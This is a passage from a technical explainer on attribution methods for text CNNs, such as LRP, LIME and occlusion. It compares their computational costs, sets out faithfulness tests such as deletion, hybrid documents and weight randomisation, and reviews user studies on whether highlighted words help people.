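The network in FIND is small enough to count the multiplications by hand. It reads 150 words, each with a vector of 300 numbers, and has ten filters each of widths two, three and four. A text of 150 words contains 149 two-word, 148 three-word and 147 four-word n-grams, so the filters need

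10 × (149 × 600 + 148 × 900 + 147 × 1,200) = 3,990,000

multiplications in a forward pass. The final layer adds only 60 for two classes.

The backward pass can take far less computation because relevance flows only through the 30 n-grams that the filters picked. This requires about 10 × (600 + 900 + 1,200) = 27,000 multiplications, one for each filter weight. The table uses this lower figure for every backward pass and ignores the final layer.

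| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM-Text | 1 | Final layer only | 3.99 million |
| LRP, gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 4.02 million |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | 8.01 million |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 201 million |
| Occlusion | 151 | 0 | 602 million |
| LIMSSE, 3,000 samples | 3,000 | 0 | 12 billion |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 5,000 | 0 | 20 billion |

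By this count, LIME needs nearly 5,000 times as many multiplications as LRP. The figure for LIMSSE assumes that the software pads each substring to 150 words. If the network accepted short inputs and skipped filters that were too wide for them, LIMSSE would need only about 126 million multiplications.

Running times follow these counts only loosely. Standard deep-learning libraries generally calculate the backward pass as a full convolution, including the multiplications by zero, so it takes about as much computation as a forward pass. LRP would then need about 8 million multiplications, still 2,500 times fewer than LIME. Graphics processors can also run many altered copies at once, which reduces LIME's disadvantage.

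LIME could take much less computation on a text CNN if its software used the slot scores. A word's slot scores don't depend on the words around it. Calculating all of them once takes 150 × 90 × 300, or about 4 million, multiplications, roughly as many as one forward pass. Calculating the n-gram scores for all 5,000 copies would then take only additions, about 44 million at most. General-purpose LIME software can't use this shortcut because it treats the classifier as a black box. The shortcut wouldn't work for transformers, because each word's representation depends on the other words.

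### Published running times

LIME's computing time caused practical difficulties in a cancer registry project. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) explained a text CNN that reads pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words). LIME took seconds per report with 5,000 samples, but the results were unstable, and it took minutes with 50,000 samples. Dhaubhadel and colleagues used gradient times input instead and combined the explanations of about 13,000 reports. LIME would have needed about nine days for that many reports, even at one minute each.

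Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) also measured computation for text CNNs, using an Nvidia Titan X graphics processor, in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. For tweets averaging 20.5 tokens, LIME needed nearly four times as many operations as gradient times input. For film reviews averaging 835 tokens, LIME needed about 13,000 times as many, and occlusion about 80 times as many. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the absolute figures can't be right. Atanasova and colleagues report about 4,300 operations for gradient times input on a film review, but a single two-word filter in that network needs about 500,000 multiplications to process one.

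Most recent timings for text are for transformers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed several methods on film reviews with two language models. Aghababaei and colleagues used a graphics processor to explain a RoBERTa classifier's output for tweets of at most five words. The closest recent comparison of LRP and Grad-CAM is in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which used satellite images. The table gives average seconds per text or image.

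| Network and input | Quicker methods | Slower methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, film reviews | Gradient times input 0.63, DeepLIFT 0.95 | Integrated gradients 6.45 |
| Mistral 7B, film reviews | Gradient times input 0.80, DeepLIFT 1.35 | Integrated gradients 9.05 |
| RoBERTa, very short tweets | DeepLIFT 0.046 | Integrated gradients 0.454 |
| Image classifier, satellite images | Grad-CAM 0.12, DeepLIFT 0.26, LRP 0.38 | LIME 28.63 |

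On the text models, methods that need more passes through the network took longer. On Llama, DeepLIFT took 1.5 times as long as gradient times input, as expected from three passes instead of two. Integrated gradients took about ten times as long, but this ratio depends on the number of steps and how many run in parallel. On the satellite images, LRP was slower than DeepLIFT even though it needs one pass fewer. *DeepFaith* (2025) also timed methods on images and reported 7 to 18 milliseconds for LRP, 4 to 14 for Grad-CAM and 49 to 111 for integrated gradients.

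LIME can be slow even on short texts. *PLEX* (2025), which explains classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, reports that LIME and SHAP took 5.67 seconds on short sentences with only 256 altered copies. PLEX avoids the copies by training a second network to imitate LIME's or SHAP's scores. For each two-class task, however, scoring 800 sentences to prepare for this training took about one hour with LIME or three with SHAP, and the training took another six. PLEX therefore saves time only if there are thousands of texts to explain.

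*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) used the Ferret library to run six explanation methods on each text. Running all six took 2 to 18 seconds per text for BERT and the newer ModernBERT on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. A wait of several seconds hardly matters to someone checking one prediction, but the difference in speed between methods becomes important when a project needs explanations for a whole collection, as it does to make word clouds.

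### The cost of making word clouds

FIND's word clouds take little computation because they need only one forward pass per training text. One FIND dataset has 3,832 training texts, all short biographies of surgeons and nurses, so making all 30 clouds for a network takes 3,832 passes. That is fewer than LIME needs to explain one prediction with 5,000 samples.

Running LRP separately for every feature would give 30 × 3,832 = 114,960 relevance vectors, each with 150 entries. If each backward pass took as many multiplications as a forward pass, the backward passes would need about 459 billion, on top of 15 billion for the forward passes. Software that followed only the winning n-grams would need about 103 million for the backward passes. Both methods find the same n-grams, so recording them during the forward pass is enough.

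Making a word cloud for a class with LRP takes one forward and one backward pass per text, or 3,832 of each for the biographies. LIME would need more than 19 million forward passes for the same cloud.

### The cost of judging them

People's time is a larger burden than computation when using FIND. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues showed each cloud to ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so a network with 30 features required 300 answers. They trained three networks for each task, for a total of 900 answers per task. For the LSTM networks, workers judged each feature's two clouds separately, which doubled the number of answers.

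The effort grows with the number of features. BERT-base, a small transformer by current standards, has 768 features before its final layer, so the same procedure would require 7,680 answers. At 20 seconds per answer, the 30-feature network would take 100 minutes and BERT-base almost 43 hours. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling BERT's attention heads instead of single features. BERT-base has 144 heads, so this would require only 1,440 answers. However, people would first need a readable summary of what each head does.

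Using fewer judges also saves time. In some of FIND's experiments, a single annotator also reviewed all the clouds, which takes 30 judgements per network instead of 300. But one person's mistake then decides what happens to a feature, when a majority of ten could have outvoted it.

The number of clouds doesn't depend on the number of texts, an advantage over reading explanations one by one. Dhaubhadel and colleagues found manual review suitable for checking a specific hypothesis on selected reports, but too difficult for thousands of them. Even a modest study of local explanations takes a lot of work. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested nine methods in three tasks on two datasets, using 100 texts per task and dataset, which made 5,400 questions. Three workers answered each question about product reviews, but only one person answered each question about scientific abstracts, which required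 a background in the subject. The study collected 10,800 answers from 488 participants.

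## Whether the word scores match what the network uses

In a text CNN with a single linear layer, LRP reproduces the network's own sums, so its word scores correctly describe how the network computed the class score. People usually go further and expect the prediction to depend on words with high relevance and not on words with relevance near zero. Most tests of these expectations change the text and measure the effect on the prediction, but some change the network instead.

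### The deletion test

If an explanation has found the words that matter, deleting those words first should change the prediction sooner than deleting words at random. Arras and colleagues tried this on one text CNN in their first paper on newsgroup posts, then extended the test to three networks in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*

The three CNNs had filters for one, two and three words, and their accuracies were 79.79%, 80.19% and 79.75%. Arras and colleagues used the 4,963 test posts that contained at least 100 words. They calculated the relevances once, on the complete post, and then deleted up to 50 words one after another. To delete a word, they replaced its vector with zeros, which leaves a blank in the text. They used three orders of deletion:

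| Posts at the start | Class that LRP explained | Words deleted first | Expected effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | True class | Highest relevance | Falls |
| Wrongly classified | True class | Lowest relevance | Rises |
| Wrongly classified | Predicted class | Highest relevance | Rises |

In all three experiments, accuracy changed fastest when words were deleted in the order given by their LRP scores. Sensitivity analysis, which scores words by their squared gradients, did better than random deletion in the first experiment but worse in the second. Its lowest scores are mostly zeros, for words that had no influence on the network, whereas LRP's lowest scores are for words that count against the true class, so deleting them can correct a mistake.

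This is good evidence that both ends of LRP's ranking are informative. It is weaker evidence that LRP is the best method, because a competing method with unsigned scores was bound to do poorly in the second experiment. Arras and colleagues also did not compare LRP with occlusion, which directly measures the effect of blanking out a word.

In the first experiment, accuracy fell more steeply for the networks with two-word and three-word filters than for the one with single-word filters. Arras and colleagues suggest that a blank also makes the surrounding words harder to interpret. They treat this as weak evidence that the wider filters had learned phrases.

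### Document vectors

Arras and colleagues also tested whether relevances help to sort texts by topic. They multiplied every number in a post's word vectors by its relevance and added up the results:

dᵢ = Σₜ Rᵢₜ xᵢₜ

Here xᵢₜ is the i-th number in the vector of word t, and Rᵢₜ is its relevance. The sum d is a vector of 300 numbers that represents the whole post. For the linear classifier, an SVM, the post's vector was the list of its word relevances.

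A nearest-neighbour classifier then gave each post the most common topic among the posts with the most similar vectors. Arras and colleagues used half of the test posts as neighbours for the other half and averaged the accuracy over ten random splits.

| Network or representation | Weights | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, two-word filters | LRP, each number | 0.8076 | 0.0041 |
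| CNN, two-word filters | Sensitivity analysis, each number | 0.7993 | 0.0045 |
| CNN, two-word filters | LRP, one weight per word | 0.7847 | 0.0043 |
| Linear classifier | LRP | 0.7978 | 0.0048 |
| Word vectors only | Rarity of each word | 0.6816 | 0.0044 |
| Word vectors only | Equal | 0.6208 | 0.0052 |

The top scores are close. LRP leads sensitivity analysis by 0.0083, or about 31 of the roughly 3,750 posts classified in each split. The CNN leads the linear classifier by 0.0098, or about 37 posts, a difference that was statistically significant only at the 0.10 level. When each word had a single weight, as in a heatmap, the CNN's vectors did worse than the linear classifier's.

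The much larger gap between the relevance-weighted vectors and the other word vectors is also hard to interpret. Arras and colleagues calculated the relevances for the class the network predicted, so the document vectors contain information about that prediction. The network was right about 80% of the time, so a nearest-neighbour classifier could reach about the same accuracy by recovering the network's predictions, even if the relevances explained them badly.

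### Where deletion and LRP disagree

In the worked example, occlusion and LRP both gave "not" a score of 2.25, but occlusion gave "good" 0.2 and LRP gave it −0.25. The scores for "good" differ because replacing it with a blank makes filter A select another n-gram, so the filter's feature falls by only 1.6 instead of the 2.5 that LRP attributes to the word. When a blank replaces "not", filters A and B still select the last two positions in the text, so the two methods agree.

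The same holds for any text CNN with one linear layer. If deleting a word doesn't change which n-gram any filter selects, the class score falls by exactly the word's relevance. If a filter switches to a new n-gram, that n-gram scores at least as high as the old one with the word blanked out, so the feature falls by no more than the word's slot score. If the word had raised the filter's score, LRP therefore overstates how much the filter depended on it. The error is likely to be larger in long or repetitive texts, where another n-gram can often score nearly as high.

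It doesn't follow that the effect of a single deletion is always the better guide. The deletion test removes many words in succession, and effects measured one at a time need not add up. LRP ranks the words "not", "service", "was", "good", while occlusion ranks them "not", "good", "service", "was". Deleting the words in these two orders gives the following class scores:

| Words deleted | LRP's order | Occlusion's order |
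|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.225 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting words in LRP's order lowers the score further at the second and third steps than deleting them in occlusion's order. Occlusion measured the effect of "good" while "not" was still in the text. Once "not" is gone, "good" counts against a negative review, so deleting it raises the score.

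### Texts with missing words

A text with blanks is unlike the texts in the training data, so the network's response to it may be unreliable. Poerner and colleagues note that deletion produces broken sentences, which may introduce effects unrelated to the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists unrealistic inputs as a weakness of occlusion, LIME and SHAP, so a deletion test shares this weakness with some of the methods it might be used to evaluate.

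The objection is weaker for a text CNN than for many other networks. A blank adds nothing to any slot score and doesn't affect n-grams that don't contain it. The networks of Arras and colleagues had also been trained on similar blanks, because words missing from the Google News vocabulary started out as zero vectors. But 50 deletions remove half of a 100-word post, and few training posts can have had so many blanks.

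The result also depends on how the word is removed. For "good", the drop was 0.2 when a blank replaced the word and 1.7 when no blank was left. Each drop measures the network's response to a different change in the text, so neither is the true importance of "good".

Researchers have proposed two main remedies. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a software framework for comparing explanation methods, uses softened versions of deletion measures because removing words completely can give inaccurate results. ROAR retrains the network on inputs with the highest-scoring parts removed. Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar, but it also produces a different network. If accuracy stays high, the new network may have learned to use evidence the original ignored.

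### Hybrid documents

To avoid broken sentences, Poerner and colleagues split the test texts into whole sentences, shuffled them, and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. After the network classified a hybrid, each explanation method scored how relevant each word was to the predicted class. The result counted as a hit if the highest-scoring word came from a text whose true label was that class.

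For example, suppose a network classifies a hybrid of ten newsgroup sentences as being about space. LRP scores a hit if the word with the highest relevance, such as "orbit", is in a sentence from a post about space, but not if it is in a sentence from a post about motorcycles. Poerner and colleagues left out hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the sentences. This removed less than 0.1% of the Yelp hybrids and 14% to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids, depending on the network.

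The text CNN used five-word filters, max-pooling and a single linear layer. The last column of the table comes from a separate test of whether the word with the highest relevance was on a list that a person had made for the text.

| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Words chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Gradient of class score × input | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
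| Gradient of probability × input | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients of probability × input | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| LIMSSE, fitted to class scores | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Size of class-score gradient | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Random word | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

On newsgroups, LRP picked a word in a sentence from the predicted class in 89% of cases, compared with 21% for a random word. Its score of 86% on Yelp is less impressive because a random word scored 66% there. Yelp has only two classes, so many sentences in a hybrid belong to the predicted one. LRP and the gradient of the class score multiplied by the input had equal scores in all three columns, as expected for a CNN with ReLUs.

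The gradient of the probability did much better on Yelp, probably because it accounts for both classes, as Poerner and colleagues suggest. LRP would choose the same words if it started from the difference between the two class scores, so it would also score about 0.95. Its weaker result on Yelp comes from its starting point, not from how it distributes relevance.

Occlusion did worse than chance on Yelp. Poerner and colleagues point out that such methods can miss important words when a text contains more evidence than one deletion removes. If a hybrid has several enthusiastic sentences, removing any single word may make little difference, although all the enthusiastic words support the prediction. A method can therefore measure the effects of deletion exactly and still fail the hybrid test.

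The hybrid test can misjudge explanations because a positive review may contain a negative or neutral sentence. A correct explanation can then count as a miss, and a poor one can count as a hit by luck. The test also uses only the top-scoring word. Poerner and colleagues recommend using the test's scores to compare methods, not as absolute measures of quality.

The comparison with words chosen by people used between 137 and 150 correctly classified posts about medicine or electronics, depending on the network. LIMSSE's lead of 0.03 over LRP on the CNN amounts to about four posts. Agreement with people is also a better measure of whether an explanation seems plausible than of whether it reflects what the network uses. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics. LRP marked the name as evidence for electronics, but the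 human annotator did not. Poerner and colleagues think the network probably learned the name, so LRP's apparent mistake is likely an accurate explanation.

### Randomising the weights

A faithful explanation should change when the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. It also compared heatmaps from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels with those from a properly trained network.

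The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced nearly the same heatmaps even when the network's weights were random. Such a method can't help anyone find errors in what a network has learned.

Gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks, gave a mixed result. After randomisation, its heatmaps still looked like the original images, and the ranking of the pixels by absolute relevance stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the input dominates the product. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their relevance is zero whatever the gradient is.

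The same thing can happen in a text CNN. Suppose the output weights of filters A, B and C in the worked example change from −0.5, 1.0 and 0.25 to 0.8, −0.3 and −0.6. The filters still pick the same n-grams, but LRP now gives different relevances:

| | "service" | "was" | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| New weights | −0.36 | −0.12 | −1.0 | 1.7 |

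The signed ranking is exactly reversed, which gives a rank correlation of −1. By absolute value, "not" and "good" are the two strongest words in both rows, and the rank correlation is 0.8. A heatmap with one colour for all relevances would hide most of the change, so LRP heatmaps for text need separate colours for positive and negative relevance.

### Propagation rules that ignore later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a more serious fault in several versions of LRP. Rules that pass on only positive contributions, such as the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, can make an explanation almost independent of the network's later layers. In a deep image classifier, this rule produced nearly identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture that contained both animals.

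This happens because the rule multiplies the relevances at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Multiplying by a rank-1 matrix puts every vector on the same line, so the later layers can change only the heatmap's overall scale or sign. Software usually removes the scale when it draws the heatmap.

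To measure this effect, Sixt and colleagues started from two random sets of relevances at a late layer and passed both back to the input. For nearly all of the modified rules, the cosine similarity of the results rose above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Even on a six-layer network, the median similarity for the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 exceeded 0.999999. Combining rules helped only partly. When the final layers used the basic rule and the convolutional layers used the alpha-beta rule, the final layers could brighten or dim regions of the heatmap but could not change the details within them.

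The criticism doesn't apply to LRP's basic rule. Sixt and colleagues found no such convergence for this rule, which they classify as a gradient method because it is equivalent to gradient times input. The rule's negative shares keep the contributions of different classes separate.

Shallow text CNNs are also less vulnerable to the problem than deep image classifiers, because one convolutional layer and one linear layer don't create a long product of matrices. Max-pooling helps too, by sending each filter's relevance to a single phrase. In the worked example, even the positive-only rule sends filter C's relevance to "service was" and filter B's to "not good", so the output weights still determine how much each phrase receives. Several hidden layers could reintroduce the problem, because the filters' shares of the relevance could converge.

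Sixt and colleagues mention another criticism, which does apply to the basic rule. Earlier research had shown that LRP can give misleading explanations even of linear models when the inputs contain noise. A model may give weight to an input only to cancel the noise in another, and LRP then assigns relevance to an input that has no connection with the class. Such an explanation correctly describes the model's arithmetic but can mislead someone trying to learn about the texts' subject.

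### Replies to the randomisation tests

Several of the researchers who introduced LRP replied to these criticisms in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which compared randomisation tests with tests that cover parts of images. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did badly in the randomisation tests but outperformed gradient times input and integrated gradients in the covering tests. Binder and colleagues argue that randomisation tests are a faulty way to rank methods.

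One of their reasons is that random noise gets an excellent score. Two unrelated noise patterns have little in common, so a method that returned noise would appear highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which could give gradient methods an undeserved advantage.

Another reason is that some parts of an explanation should stay the same. If the lower layers discard an input, it can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. This applies especially well to text CNNs. FIND's networks have 30 filters that cover at most four words each, so at least 30 words of a 150-word text lie outside every winning n-gram. Those words should keep a relevance of zero when the output weights are randomized. A method that gave them nonzero scores would look more sensitive to the weights but would be less faithful to the network.

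Large features also tend to remain important. In the worked example, filter B's feature is 3.0 and filter C's is 0.8. If both output weights were drawn at random from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero, filter C's contribution would be larger in absolute value than filter B's only about one time in six. The relevance of "not good" would therefore usually stay larger than that of "service was", and this similarity to the original scores would be correct.

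Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to changes in the weights, but they recommend using randomisation only to check for any response, not to rank the methods that pass. LRP's basic rule passes such a check on a text CNN, because changing the output weights changes the relevances in proportion. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. On specially designed images with several objects, guided backpropagation passed as well as the ordinary gradient did.

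Researchers also disagree about what the problematic heatmaps mean. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets them as showing the information a network used, not as scores for the inputs. On that reading, they could still help locate evidence in a text but couldn't show whether a word counted for or against a class.

### When faithfulness measures disagree

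Different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common ones:

- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the words that an explanation selects are missing. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words remain. Lower is better.
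- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the changes in score that an explanation predicts and the changes that occur. Lower is better.

The worked example is enough to produce a disagreement. LRP's two highest-scoring words are "not" and "service", while occlusion's are "not" and "good". With blanks for the missing words and the class score as the measure, the results are:

| Selected words | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
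|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "service" (LRP) | −0.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| "not", "good" (occlusion) | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.05 | 0.15 |

LRP's choice scores better on comprehensiveness, and occlusion's scores better on sufficiency. Occlusion also scores better on infidelity if the test blanks one word at a time, because its word scores are the changes in output that those blanks cause. Occlusion's error is therefore zero, whereas LRP's average squared error is about 0.05, nearly all of it from the word "good".

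Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation should show about the model, so the setting has to justify the choice of measure. Someone who wants to know which words to remove from a review to change the prediction could use comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is more relevant to someone who will see only a short extract and wants it to support the same prediction. LRP is meant to show something more limited than either, since it divides up a score the network has already calculated.

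In practice, some faithfulness measures agree well. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read both the text and the layout of documents, compared how nine of these measures ranked explanation methods. Five of them, including sufficiency, correlated strongly with one another. One correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65, and another correlated with only one measure, and weakly. The remaining two did not correlate with the rest. Agreement is only limited evidence that the measures are accurate, because measures that rely on similar deletions can share the same errors.

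*Normalized AOPC* (2024) examines a common summary of the deletion test, the average drop in a model's score as words are deleted. The highest and lowest possible values of this average depend on the model, so a larger drop in one model doesn't prove that its explanations are better. Rescaling each result by the range possible for that model corrects for this. Arras and colleagues avoided the problem by not comparing the CNN with the linear classifier in their deletion test.

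### Stability under retraining

Random choices during training can be enough to make two networks reach the same predictions for different reasons. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained the same transformer 200 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They kept only the networks with similar accuracy and only the texts on which those networks all agreed. They then measured how well each network's LRP scores correlated with the average scores of the others.

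The results depended on what the networks had to learn. In one task, the sentences were identical except for the name, which was either "John" or "James". The LRP scores were almost perfectly stable and highlighted the name. In another task, one class always contained "John" and the other had a random word instead. For the class without "John", the average correlation was only about 0.7, although every network classified the test sentences perfectly.

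LRP can only score words that are in the text, so it can't highlight the absence of a word such as "John". A text CNN could predict a class marked by a missing word because of that class's output bias. An explanation would show this only if it kept the bias's contribution separate from the word scores.

Loncour and colleagues also found more stable explanations for scientific abstracts than for news articles. The models classified the abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics, which use distinctive vocabularies, and the articles as factual reporting or opinion, a distinction that may depend more on how words relate to each other. The models were transformers, so the numbers don't apply to text CNNs, though CNN filters also start from random weights. Instability doesn't show that LRP is unfaithful, because explanations should differ if two networks rely on different words. But a word that appears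 in only one network's explanation is weak evidence about the task.

### Stability under small changes to the text

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the most important word changed after small edits. They scored each word by how much the predicted class's probability changed when the word was omitted. They made 64,800 comparisons across six transformers and three collections of texts.

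For BERT and RoBERTa, the top word changed in about 47% of comparisons. The rate was almost the same when Zhang and colleagues considered only edits that left the predicted class unchanged. The type of edit made a large difference:

| Edit | Average rate for BERT and RoBERTa | Average rate for four larger language models |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting random words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
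| Synonyms or translation into German and back | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

Rewordings that preserved the meaning therefore rarely changed the top word. The high rates for deletion and shuffling may be overstated, because the published formula compares the top word's position before and after the edit, not the word itself. If the software did the same, deleting an earlier word would count as a change even if the top word stayed the same. The rates are also limited evidence about faithfulness, because deleting an important word should change the explanation.

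These experiments did not cover one source of instability in text CNNs. If a filter scores one phrase 3.00 and another 2.99, replacing a word in the first with a close synonym might lower its score to 2.98, and the filter would switch to the second phrase. The feature's value would fall by only 0.01 and the prediction would barely change, but LRP would move all of the filter's relevance to a different part of the text. Listing the filter's second-best n-gram and its score would show readers when an explanation depends on such a narrow margin.

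## Whether people can use the highlighted words

Automatic tests measure how a network responds when its input or weights change, but they don't show whether a person learns anything from an explanation. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used three tasks to study this for text CNNs, each based on a different use of explanations: recognising a poor model, justifying a prediction, and deciding a case when the network is uncertain.

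A group of 367 Mechanical Turk workers answered the questions on positive and negative Amazon product reviews. Another 121 people answered the questions on abstracts of computer science, mathematics and physics papers from the website arXiv, and all were graduates or postgraduate students in those subjects or engineering. The CNNs reached F1 scores of 0.90 on the reviews and 0.94 on the abstracts. The reviews were harder because many mention both good and bad points, whereas a few technical terms can reveal the subject of an abstract.

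### Three tasks

For each task and collection, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni chose 100 texts, half of them classified correctly. Each explanation showed up to three words or n-grams as evidence.

- To choose the better model, participants saw a text twice, with the evidence of a different network highlighted each time, and picked the network that seemed more reasonable. Both networks had predicted the same class.
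- To guess the predicted class, participants saw only the evidence. The network had given its prediction a probability above 0.9. A guess counted as right if it matched the prediction, even when the prediction was wrong.
- To decide an uncertain case, participants saw the predicted class, the class probabilities, and up to three pieces each of evidence and counter-evidence, but not the text. They had to guess the true class. The network's highest probability was below 0.7.

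A confident answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and an unconfident answer scored 0.5 or −0.5. In the first two tasks, participants could also state no preference, which scored 0.

The first task needed a weaker network for each collection. For Amazon, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni stopped training after one pass through the data instead of eight, which gave an F1 score of 0.81. For arXiv, they trained the network on one narrow topic per subject, such as quantum physics for physics, and its F1 score on the full range of abstracts was 0.85.

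### Nine methods, including decision trees

The study compared LIME, Grad-CAM-Text, LRP, DeepLIFT, decision trees and random selection. LRP, DeepLIFT and random selection each had one version that showed single words and another that showed n-grams. The n-gram versions of LRP and DeepLIFT summed the word relevances in every run of two, three or four words and showed the runs with the highest totals.

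The decision trees imitate the part of the network that turns features into a class. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and here each question asks whether one feature exceeds a threshold. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni built their explanations in four steps:

1. Run the training texts through the CNN and record the features and the predicted classes.
2. For each class, train a tree to predict from the features whether the CNN will choose that class.
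3. For each feature, find the class whose score correlates with it most strongly over the training texts.
4. To explain a prediction, follow the text's path through the predicted class's tree and collect the n-gram behind every feature that exceeds its threshold. The n-gram is evidence if its feature correlates most strongly with the predicted class, and counter-evidence otherwise.

In the worked example, the tree for negative reviews might test whether filter B's feature is above 2. For "service was not good" the feature is 3.0, so the method would collect "not good". It would list the phrase as evidence if high values of the feature usually occurred with high scores for a negative review.

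The trees reproduced the networks' predictions with F1 scores of 0.85 on Amazon and 0.89 on arXiv, so some of their explanations do not describe how the CNN made its decision. The trees are also too large to read as global explanations. Each Amazon tree for the better network had more than 5,500 nodes, compared with 325 to 565 for arXiv. Individual explanations were short, however, averaging 2.00 n-grams for Amazon and 1.77 for arXiv.

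### What participants could do with the explanations

The table gives the average scores over all 100 texts.

| Method | Better model, Amazon | Better model, arXiv | Predicted class, Amazon | Predicted class, arXiv | Uncertain case, Amazon | Uncertain case, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
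| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

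On Amazon, no method clearly showed which network was weaker. Grad-CAM-Text had the highest score, 0.07, but it was not significantly better than random words. On arXiv, when both networks had classified the abstract correctly, LRP with n-grams scored 0.24 and DeepLIFT with n-grams scored 0.22. Each of these figures comes from 50 answers, so its standard error could be as high as 0.14.

The workers also disagreed with one another about the Amazon networks. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.05 for this task. With confidence ignored, it was 0.37 for guessing the predicted class and 0.50 for the uncertain cases. There is no kappa for arXiv because only one person answered each question.

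Agreement may have been low because the highlights revealed little about the networks, or because the workers had different ideas of what "reasonable" meant. The choice of texts also made the task difficult, because two networks that predict the same class may well rely on similar phrases. The result is good evidence that an untrained person can't identify a weaker model from one explained prediction. It is much less informative about which method would work best if people saw many predictions.

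Factors unrelated to the networks also influenced participants' choices. When two explanations seemed about equally good, participants preferred the one with more evidence. This may have disadvantaged the decision trees, which usually gave fewer phrases for the better network. Some participants also marked down fragments that cut across sentences.

The methods differed most on the task where participants guessed the predicted class. If every answer had been confident, LIME's score of 0.69 on Amazon would mean about 85% of guesses were right, and the 0.13 for LRP with single words would mean about 57%. LIME, Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees did not differ significantly on Amazon, but LIME scored clearly higher on arXiv.

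For the uncertain cases, a participant who always accepted the network's prediction would score about zero, because half of the predictions were right. Most participants seem to have done something similar. Even with random words, the average Amazon score was 0.53 for correctly classified reviews and −0.43 for misclassified ones.

LRP with n-grams had the highest score on the uncertain arXiv cases, 0.17. It scored 0.60 on correctly classified abstracts and −0.26 on misclassified ones, compared with 0.29 and −0.25 for random n-grams. Its advantage over random n-grams therefore came entirely from abstracts the network had classified correctly, and it did not help participants correct the network's mistakes more often than random n-grams did. On the misclassified abstracts, it misled participants less than Grad-CAM-Text, which scored −0.45.

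### One review, five explanations

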